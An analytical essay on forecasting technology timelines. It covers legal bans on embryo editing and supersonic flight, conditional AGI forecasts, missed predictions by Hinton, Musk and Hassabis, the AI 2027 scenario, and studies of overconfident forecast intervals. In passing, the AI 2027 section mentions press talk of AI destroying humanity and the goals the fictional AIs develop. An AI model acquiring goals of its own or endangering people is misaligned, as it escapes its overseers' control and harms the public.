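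The reason a technology might not arrive matters when a forecaster extends the period forecast. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance that a robot will not arrive by 2050. If the reason is slow engineering, extending the forecast to 2070 should remove most of that 10%. If the reason is a ban, the extra twenty years will reduce the 10% only if someone is likely to lift the ban during that time.

### Four causes of a block

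Some milestones are physically impossible. Robots that ran only on Binder's thin-film solar panels could not double in number every day, because the panels would take at least about three days to generate the energy used to make them, which limits doubling to about once every two days. Physics is unlikely to rule out household robots, though, since people already do the same chores with two hands and ordinary eyesight.

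A product may also have no buyers at any price its maker could afford to charge. Binder cites remote manipulators as evidence of good robot hardware, but each one needs a human operator, so they were worth buying only where a person could not be present. In an ordinary factory, the machine and its operator would cost more than the operator alone. AI that could control the machine would remove the cost of the operator, so a lack of buyers can end quickly once a single cost falls.

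Governments can ban a technology outright, as many have done with pregnancies that start from gene-edited embryos.

An accident or a political reversal can also halt work that was legal and making progress. This blocks the milestone only if no one else can or will continue. Cruise's robotaxi business never recovered from its 2023 accident, but Waymo carried on, so the accident did not block driverless taxis.

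### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, so any resulting child can pass the change on. Its supporters hope to use it against inherited diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018. A forecast of "the first baby from an edited embryo" would therefore already have come true, but regulatory approval remains blocked.

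He Jiankui made the announcement just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The summit's organizers said that clinical trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a path towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, then called for a moratorium on heritable editing. He Jiankui went to prison for three years, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

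Most other governments had similar rules. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. It found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it, according to the abstract reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021).

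The United States uses the federal budget to block human trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. Congress forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving applications for them. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the provision is again in the spending bill for 2027, which the House passed in June. Because the provision is part of an annual spending law, it would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it. Congress has kept it for years, which suggests that few politicians want to be responsible for ending it.

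The technology has improved a lot since 2018. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, make more precise changes than the CRISPR tool He used. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University used base editing on early human embryos with remarkable precision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. At least two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are now working on embryo editing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

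So far, the law on edited embryos has mostly become stricter. Japan's guidelines already barred researchers from implanting them but carried no penalty, according to JST (2025), the country's science and technology agency. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting them a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, as Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports. Basic research remains legal. Lawmakers seem to have found the ban more urgent as editing tools improved, because they now had to take seriously the possibility that someone would use them.

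Safety is the main reason for the ban. An editing mistake could harm the child and the child's descendants, and most scientists still consider it too early to try heritable editing. The benefit is also small, because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already use in vitro fertilization (IVF), screen the embryos and implant a healthy one. Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that editing would help only a tiny fraction of people.

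Some of those people have a strong case. One couple in TecnoAndroid's article went through three rounds of IVF and got eight chromosomally normal embryos, but only three were free of the father's disease variant. When both parents carry two copies of a harmful variant, every embryo inherits the disease and screening can't help. These families are too few to put much pressure on a legislature, although a European poll published in July 2026 found that more people supported embryo editing than opposed it.

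In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), three gene-therapy organizations repeated their May 2025 call for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Governments would still have to change their laws when the moratorium expired, and the proposal would not require them to, so the delay could last beyond 2035.

### Supersonic flight over American land

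The American ban on supersonic flight over land is older, and its history shows more clearly how a block can loosen. Aircraft flying faster than sound produce a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested public tolerance by having jets produce eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the agency received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 damage claims. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the test.

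Three-quarters of a city is still a large majority, and the FAA presented the survey as a success. But the opponents were better organized than the supporters. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a citizens' league against the boom in 1967, and environmental groups and sceptical economists joined the campaign. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the country except with special permission.

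The FAA did not intend the ban to be permanent. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) recalls that the agency said in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly at supersonic speeds without a boom reaching the ground. It banned the speed itself because nobody could yet control the boom or say how much of it was acceptable. The rule had no expiry date, so it would stay in force until someone changed it. The FAA also failed to complete the separate noise rules that new supersonic airliners would need for take-off and landing. It proposed limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, and proposed new ones in 2020 before turning to an international standard.

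In February 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a sonic boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, relies on layers of air bending the shock wave back upwards, and it works only in certain weather. Engineers had known the theory for decades but only recently had computer models good enough to apply it, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). Four months after the flight, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The flight made repeal easier to defend, but the FAA says the president's order accelerated its work, so repeal probably required both.

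The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025. The FAA published only a proposal, on 2 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the pressure of any boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, about an eighteenth of Concorde's peak. The 1973 ban was still in force when public comments closed on 17 August.

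The FAA has also eased environmental review for supersonic test flights, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The agency planned to propose another rule later in 2026, according to FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). The president's order requires final noise standards by June 2027. The FAA doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of an airliner based on the July proposal alone. If the repeal goes through, the block will have become an ordinary delay, whose length a forecaster can estimate from the remaining steps.

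Lifting the ban may still not bring supersonic travel back, because the ban was never the only obstacle. A forecaster who attributed the whole 50-year gap to it would expect too much from its repeal. Concorde could legally fly over the ocean from 1976 until its retirement in 2003, and only two airlines, both state-owned, ever bought it. The British and French governments subsidized it heavily, a return ticket cost $7,000, and a fatal crash in 2000 drove many customers away. Boom Supersonic reports 130 orders and preorders, which suggests some demand, but airlines will not know whether the aircraft can make money until they fly it.

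### Would a ban on robots last?

Binder argues that no government could block an automated robot industry for long. He accepts that regulation would slow it down, but gives four reasons why a complete ban would fail:

1. Companies could build the industry almost anywhere.
2. The places that allowed it would make enormous profits.
3. A ban would work only if every country kept to it.
4. The temptation to break it would never fade.

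Being able to move elsewhere does not seem to be enough. A fertility clinic with a good laboratory is much easier to set up than a robot factory, and the law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. But in September 2026, eight years after He's announcement, this was still a fear about the future. A robot industry might also be harder to move than Binder suggests, because it needs advanced chips that only a few companies know how to make. The governments that control those companies could therefore restrict robots well beyond their own borders.

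A company can't escape a ban by moving abroad if its customers need to use the product in the country that banned it. An airline can't avoid a ban on flights between New York and Los Angeles by moving to Singapore. The same is true of household robots, which have to fold laundry where the family lives. If Germany banned them, German homes would have none, even if they were common in Poland. Binder's argument is about factories, which can use robots abroad and export their products to countries that ban the robots.

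The main weakness in comparing his argument with these cases is that the profits are small. Permissive places gained very little from supersonic flight, and embryo editing would help few families as long as companies use it only to prevent disease. Neither case shows what happens when breaking a ban makes a country rich. Embryo editing would be a harder test if parents could use it to choose traits such as intelligence. Tie rules this out for Origin, but the gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov told NPR that companies in the field are really in the business of improving babies.

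Binder is probably right that every country would have to cooperate, but cooperation may be easier than he expects. Baylis and colleagues found that none of the 106 countries they surveyed explicitly permitted heritable editing, even though 31 did not prohibit it. Binder predicts that "Someone would say yes", and in 2018 a scientist in China did create gene-edited babies. China imprisoned the scientist and tightened the law instead of promoting the work to get ahead of its rivals. It might have acted differently if the technology had promised to double its industrial output.

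The supersonic ban supports Binder's point about temptation. The United States still wanted to compete 52 years after the FAA imposed the ban, when a president ordered its repeal under the title "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". The FAA also describes its proposal as a way to put the country ahead in setting global standards. But most forecasts cover far less than 52 years, so a ban can fail eventually, as Binder predicts, and still keep a robot from arriving by 2050.

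An automated economy would put much more pressure on a ban. If a permissive country's output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and its neighbours would have to worry about its army as well as its wealth. But the pressure would build slowly at first, because electricity output takes about four years to double in Binder's own model. A ban could easily survive that long. If the necessary AI arrived in 2042, an eight-year ban would block the industry until 2050.

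His argument is therefore fairly strong against a permanent worldwide ban on robot factories, and weaker against a ban of five or ten years. It applies even less well to medicines, because a country that approved a treatment early might attract some patients from abroad but would not outproduce its neighbours.

### Putting "never" into the numbers

A forecaster can allow for the blocked scenario by asking whether the milestone will happen at all, and then when it will happen if it does. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in this format. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates assuming this would happen.

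The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The definition leaves out physical work, so the answers are a good example of how to state a forecast but not evidence of when robots will arrive.

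The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply:

overall chance by year t = chance it happens at all × chance it has happened by year t, if it happens

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is 40%. The overall median therefore comes later, when the chance in the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 50%). That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens, so their overall chance by 2047 is 40%.

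The result depends heavily on the chance that AGI happens at all. The next table changes only that chance and keeps the experts' conditional dates the same.

| Chance it happens before 2100 | Overall median |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 80% | 2057–2058 |
| 67% | 2065 |
| Below 50% | None before 2100 |

Multiplying the panel's medians gives only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 20% that AGI happens at all, and chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that, if it does, it happens by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall chances of 50%, 16% and 18%, with a median of 18%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the experts who are most confident that AGI will happen also expect it soonest. That is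 plausible, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

The remaining 20% includes worlds where AGI is impossible, where governments ban it, where it arrives in 2101, and where it exists but half the panel disputes that it does. It is therefore not the probability that AGI never arrives. To estimate how much of the 20% reflects a true block, a forecaster has to ask about each cause separately.

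One way to forecast when a legal ban will stop blocking a treatment is to estimate the chance that the ban ends in any given year. Suppose the American ban on trials of heritable editing has a 2% chance of ending each year from 2027, approval would take ten years after that, and half of heritable editing programmes would succeed. For approval by the end of 2050, the ban has to end by the end of 2040. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%, so the overall chance of approval is about 12%. If the ban had a 5% chance of ending each year, the overall chance would be about 26%.

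The supersonic ban, still in force after 53 years, is weak evidence for a figure near 2%, because it is a famous example only because it has lasted so long. People seldom write about bans that governments repealed after three years. A fair estimate would need a list of technology bans chosen without knowing how long they lasted.

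## Why a single near-term date misleads

A forecaster who has weighed all four scenarios has a spread of dates and some chance that the milestone never arrives. The public usually hears a single year, often an early one. Five mistakes can turn a reasonable forecast into a misleading date:

1. Reporting the most likely year as if it were the median.
2. Dropping the condition, such as "after powerful AI".
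3. Treating a demonstration as if widespread use were about to follow.
4. Planning a chain of steps without multiplying their probabilities.
5. Leaving out the chance that the milestone never arrives.

A forecast can contain any one of these five without the others, but each normally makes the date too early, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

When every step in a plan looks safe, it is easy to overlook how likely the whole plan is to run late. The household-robot plan with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be on time, has only a 33% chance of staying on schedule. If each late step delays the plan by a year, it has a 41% chance of finishing one year late and a 26% chance of finishing at least two years late. The median finish is a year after the planned date, even though the odds for each step were estimated correctly. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance of finishing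 on time, each step would need about a 96% chance.

The steps in a real project are seldom independent. If a project is equally likely to have a strong team, with a 95% chance of finishing each step on time, or a weak one, with a 65% chance, each step still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance of finishing all five steps on time is 44%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent.

Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic. If they split a project into ten parts and give each a 90% chance of success, they will get a 35% chance that the whole project succeeds, even if the engineers could work around most of the failures.

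### Four dated claims

| Claim | Made in | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Missed for the whole job, partly true for reading images |
| Tesla will build several thousand Optimus robots that do useful work | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Isomorphic Labs will have AI-designed drugs in human trials | January 2025 | End of 2025, later changed to end of 2026 | First date missed; second runs to 31 December |
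| AI could bring the end of disease | April 2025 | About 2035 | Open |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, although "it might be ten years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

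The forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts the longer deadline in November 2026. By then radiologists were doing very well. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Gans cites average pay of $520,000 that year, while *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives $571,000.

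How wrong Hinton was depends on the milestone. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said in 2025 he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim has some support. By early 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. Some of these devices read particular images at least as well as qualified radiologists. But most models look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a normal day's work.

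Hinton's larger error was to predict the future of a profession from one of its tasks. Gans notes that diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. If AI did all of it, each radiologist could handle 50% more patients, and 50% more scans would keep all of them busy. Hinton now accepts both points. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that cheaper readings had led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to people.

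Following his advice could have done harm. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training people in 2016, a shortage would have started around 2021. That was the first date he gave for AI to take over, but AI was not ready by then.

Later accounts have added mistakes. Townhall reports that Hinton predicted the end of the profession within five years, which leaves out the "ten" and turns a claim about performance into one about jobs. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technicians mostly operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

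Tesla's target for Optimus, its humanoid robot, failed within a year. On an earnings call in January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the internal plan was to build about 10,000 of the robots that year. He thought Tesla would probably miss that number, but he expected it to make several thousand and was confident that they would be doing useful things by December. On an earnings call a year later, he said Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing any material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

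Musk's statement was more careful than a "10,000 robots" headline suggests, because it included a lower number. But meeting it still required Tesla to finish a design, find suppliers, build the robots and teach them a job, all within eleven months. The company had shown Optimus doing simple tasks, but that was evidence for only some of these steps. Its missed dates for driverless cars had the same problem.

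Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. At Davos in January 2025, he said he hoped Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. In January 2026 he changed the date to the end of 2026. A one-year slip is ordinary in drug development, and he had only expressed a hope, but the expected wait from his first statement still doubled, from 11 months to 23. The first dose is also only the second medical milestone, and an easier one than approval. If the head of a company can be a year out on when its own first trial will start, forecasts of approvals and cures need much wider margins.

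In an April 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Hassabis said that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", and added that he didn't see why not. He was describing what is possible, so his statement is closer to a fast scenario than to a median. Restating it as "AI will cure all disease by 2035" leaves out the doubt he expressed.

The claim is still open and may never be settled, because Hassabis gave no test for the end of disease. The date would be very hard to meet on any strict reading. A drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, so work on the last cure would have had to start by 2025. Even if fast discovery and a very strong drug cut that to 3.5 years, researchers would have to start on the last disease by about mid-2031, and their first drug would have to work.

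### AI 2027

The best-known dated forecast about AI, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, is harder to criticize because its team did much of what a careful forecaster should do. Published in April 2025, it is a detailed story about a fictional AI company. In the story, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by December. The team, which included former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record, published probability distributions alongside the story.

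In one of the scenario's two endings, the race to build more powerful AI continues, and robots follow within a year. The governments of the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive most rules. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they convert existing factories. By the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster.

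The scenario's robot buildup is extremely fast, even compared with other fast forecasts. In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million in about four years. Bank of America projects that 1.2 million humanoids will ship in 2030, a tenth of the scenario's annual rate at the end of 2028.

Medicine is only slightly slower in the story. New drugs appear every week in 2028 and move through the FDA at a speed that is unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow". By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, two years after superintelligence, compared with Amodei's five to ten years after powerful AI.

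The AI Futures Project's most likely year for AGI was 2027, but this was not its median estimate. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what Kokotajlo and Lifland believed at different times.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
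|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was roughly 2070, so it moved by more than 40 years before the scenario came out. Anyone who planned around either man's early date would have had to redo their plans several times.

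When the scenario was published, Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the team had medians later than 2027. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. But the scenario's own website had no note explaining the difference between 2027 and the medians until November 2025, and the team admits that it didn't report its medians very prominently.

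### A postponed apocalypse

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and other outlets followed. The Hungarian outlet Qubit ran the headline *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), or "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling".

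Several reports, including Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, repeated 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Comparing that with the 2027 in the scenario's title suggests a delay of about seven years. According to the team, several newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with the output of a new model run at median settings. The newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo, although the settings were Lifland's.

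Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. These figures follow the team's assumption that a forecast naming only a year means the middle of that year. Reporters made the delay look much larger by comparing different statistics from different people.

The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shifted his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The larger change came in November, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive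 in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario predicted, and that the gap grew from June to October. Even so, 2027 is a serious possibility again after newspapers dismissed it in January.

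In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that their earlier material implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of them were assuming no such slowdowns. They now make every forecast conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows it down. If professional forecasters can lose track of a condition in their own work, people who read only a headline have little chance of noticing that it is missing.

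None of these medians is a forecast of when robots or medicines will arrive. Suppose the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 is 35% to 65%, as the team now estimates. Suppose also that, if such AI arrives by then, factories have a 20% chance of making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The chance of both is then 7% to 13%. The 20% is invented for illustration, but a robot forecast needs some estimate of that second chance, and "2027 after all" doesn't include one.

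### The case for naming a year

Dates have advantages. *AI 2027* argues that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, and that writing out the whole story makes forecasters notice questions they would otherwise miss. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs develop in the story.

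The dates in AI 2027 have already proved useful because forecasters can compare them with actual progress and adjust the remaining ones, which they couldn't do with a prediction that AI will "transform society in the coming years". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. A milestone that comes 20 months into the scenario would take about 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%.

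Readers also can't learn much from a date without a probability. Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear how likely the company considers this, although a phrase such as "we expect" sounds like more than 50%. Missing that date would be unremarkable for a forecast made with 55% confidence but a serious failure for one made with 95%.

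The best argument for a single date is that people have to plan. A company can't open a factory "between 2029 and 2050". But the right date for a plan depends on what it costs to be wrong, and it need not be the most likely year. If each year of being unprepared costs b and each year of preparing too early costs a, the cheapest date to be ready is the one by which

chance of arrival = a ÷ (a + b)

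The hypothetical forecast for laundry robots has a median arrival date at the end of 2032. A company that loses three times as much by being late as by being early should be ready when the chance of arrival reaches 25%, in early 2030. A company that loses three times as much by being early should wait until the chance reaches 75%, in 2040. The two companies can use the same forecast and correctly choose dates ten years apart.

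A plan built around a single date, whether early or late, would need a fallback in case that date is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that, for AI in general, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Confident lateness

People who are tired of missed dates can become too pessimistic. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier.

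State of AI maintains that its doubts about humanoid robots may still prove right, but it wrongly assumed that investors would wait for proof that the robots could make money. Investors were willing to pay for the chance that they might. It now recommends that forecasters specify whether they are predicting technical capability, repeat deployment, profit per robot or funding. This seems right, though the four are connected. Investment pays for factories and training data that could make a robot work sooner, even though it doesn't show that the robot works.

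Experts have also predicted that AI results would come much later than they did. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI system to score about 13% by June 2022 and to reach 50% only in 2025, but a Google model scored 50% in June 2022. Lifland wrote the following month that he and "the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on MATH and on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. He moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050, a change that now looks far too small.

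His team's forecast was too late again in 2026. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, but METR's report implies that it was. The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, but it shows that forecasters known for early dates can also be too late.

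Not every forecast should move earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a group of forecasters who expected more progress in 2025 than AI made. The developments that came sooner than expected involved software and money, so, like the expert panel's misses on programming tests, they are weaker evidence about when a household robot or a new drug will arrive.

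The critic Gary Marcus has made one of the firmest predictions that AGI will arrive late. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* (November 2025), he wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any other time in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That prediction remains open. He added that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median at the time was around 2030, so he was close to 50/50 on that question.

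## How wide an interval should be and how to state it

Forecasters who are sometimes too early and sometimes too late need wider intervals. About one outcome in five will fall outside well-calibrated 80% intervals, but when researchers check, they usually find far more misses.

### How often people's intervals miss

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), which first circulated as a draft in 1969, describes an early test at Harvard. Business students estimated ten quantities they did not know. For each, they gave a range, judging that the true value had a 1% chance of falling below it and a 1% chance of falling above it. About 98% of the true values should have fallen inside these ranges, but in two of the groups only 61% did. The students then received a long report on their mistakes, which advised them to widen their ranges, and answered ten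 new questions. This time 77% of the true values fell inside, so the students still missed more than ten times as often as they intended.

Asking for more certainty made little difference. One group's 98% intervals missed 46% of the time, and another group's 99.8% intervals missed 40% of the time. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that software developers gave equally wide ranges for how long a job would take whether researchers asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence. The stated percentage may therefore have little to do with how the forecaster chose the range.

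The wording of the question matters more. In 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. For some questions, people gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. For others, they gave each end separately, first a value they were 90% sure the answer was above and then one they were 90% sure it was below. The two requests are logically equivalent, but the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate ends 57% of the time. Asking for each end separately probably helped because it made people search their memories twice.

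Experts' ranges contain the outcome more often than the public's, but still less often than they should. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, clinicians and other specialists in April 2020. They asked for 75% ranges on four questions, including how many people in the UK would die of Covid-19 that year. Depending on the question, 36% to 57% of the experts gave a range that contained the outcome, compared with 8% to 20% of the public. The experts' median forecast was 30,000 deaths, and the official count was 75,346.

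Clinical trials are a closer parallel to medical timelines. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the researchers who led the trials gave an average chance of 60% that their trial would meet its main goal, and 43% of the trials did. They were much worse at predicting their schedules, giving an average chance of 72% that their trial would close on time, when 13% did.

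Fast, frequent feedback seems to help forecasters judge how confident to be. When American weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, gave ranges for the next day's high temperature, 54% of the temperatures fell inside their 50% ranges and 79% inside their 75% ranges. Economic forecasters also get regular feedback, but more slowly and on harder questions. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Someone who predicts when household robots will arrive may wait 20 years for a single result.

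AI models have the same weakness. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, gave 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search older news articles. No model's 90% intervals contained the answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%. Most models did well on answers between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% on answers above 100,000, so a model's interval for the future number of robots may be especially likely to miss. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the gap may have narrowed since.

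The last column of the table is a rough calculation of how much wider the intervals should have been. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

| Forecasters | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard students, before feedback | 98% | 61% | 2.7 times |
| Harvard students, after feedback | 98% | 77% | 1.9 times |
| Soll and Klayman's participants, single range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 times |
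| Soll and Klayman's participants, each end separately | 80% | 57% | 1.6 times |
| British Covid-19 experts | 75% | 36–57% | 1.5–2.5 times |
| Best AI model tested, April 2026 | 90% | 79% | 1.3 times |

### Why intervals are too narrow, and how to widen them

One explanation is that people don't know how little they know. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found evidence for another explanation. They asked 594 people about quantities that vary within a city, such as commuting times and house prices. Each person assigned probabilities to ranges of values for, say, the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia.

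On average, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, but they should have been wider. Someone who doesn't know whether the typical commute is 20 or 40 minutes should give a wider distribution than the Census Bureau, which does know. Soll and colleagues told half the participants the true median. This made their answers more accurate but didn't make their distributions narrower, so the other participants had apparently made no extra allowance for not knowing the median. The researchers conclude that people are aware of their ignorance but don't know how to include it in their distributions.

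A forecaster can easily make the same mistake with robots by allowing for factories taking anywhere from one to two years to build, but forgetting that the assumed doubling time could be wrong by a factor of three. Technology forecasters who received briefings on policy, economics and society before answering gave wider ranges than those who did not, perhaps because the briefings reminded them of other things that could go wrong.

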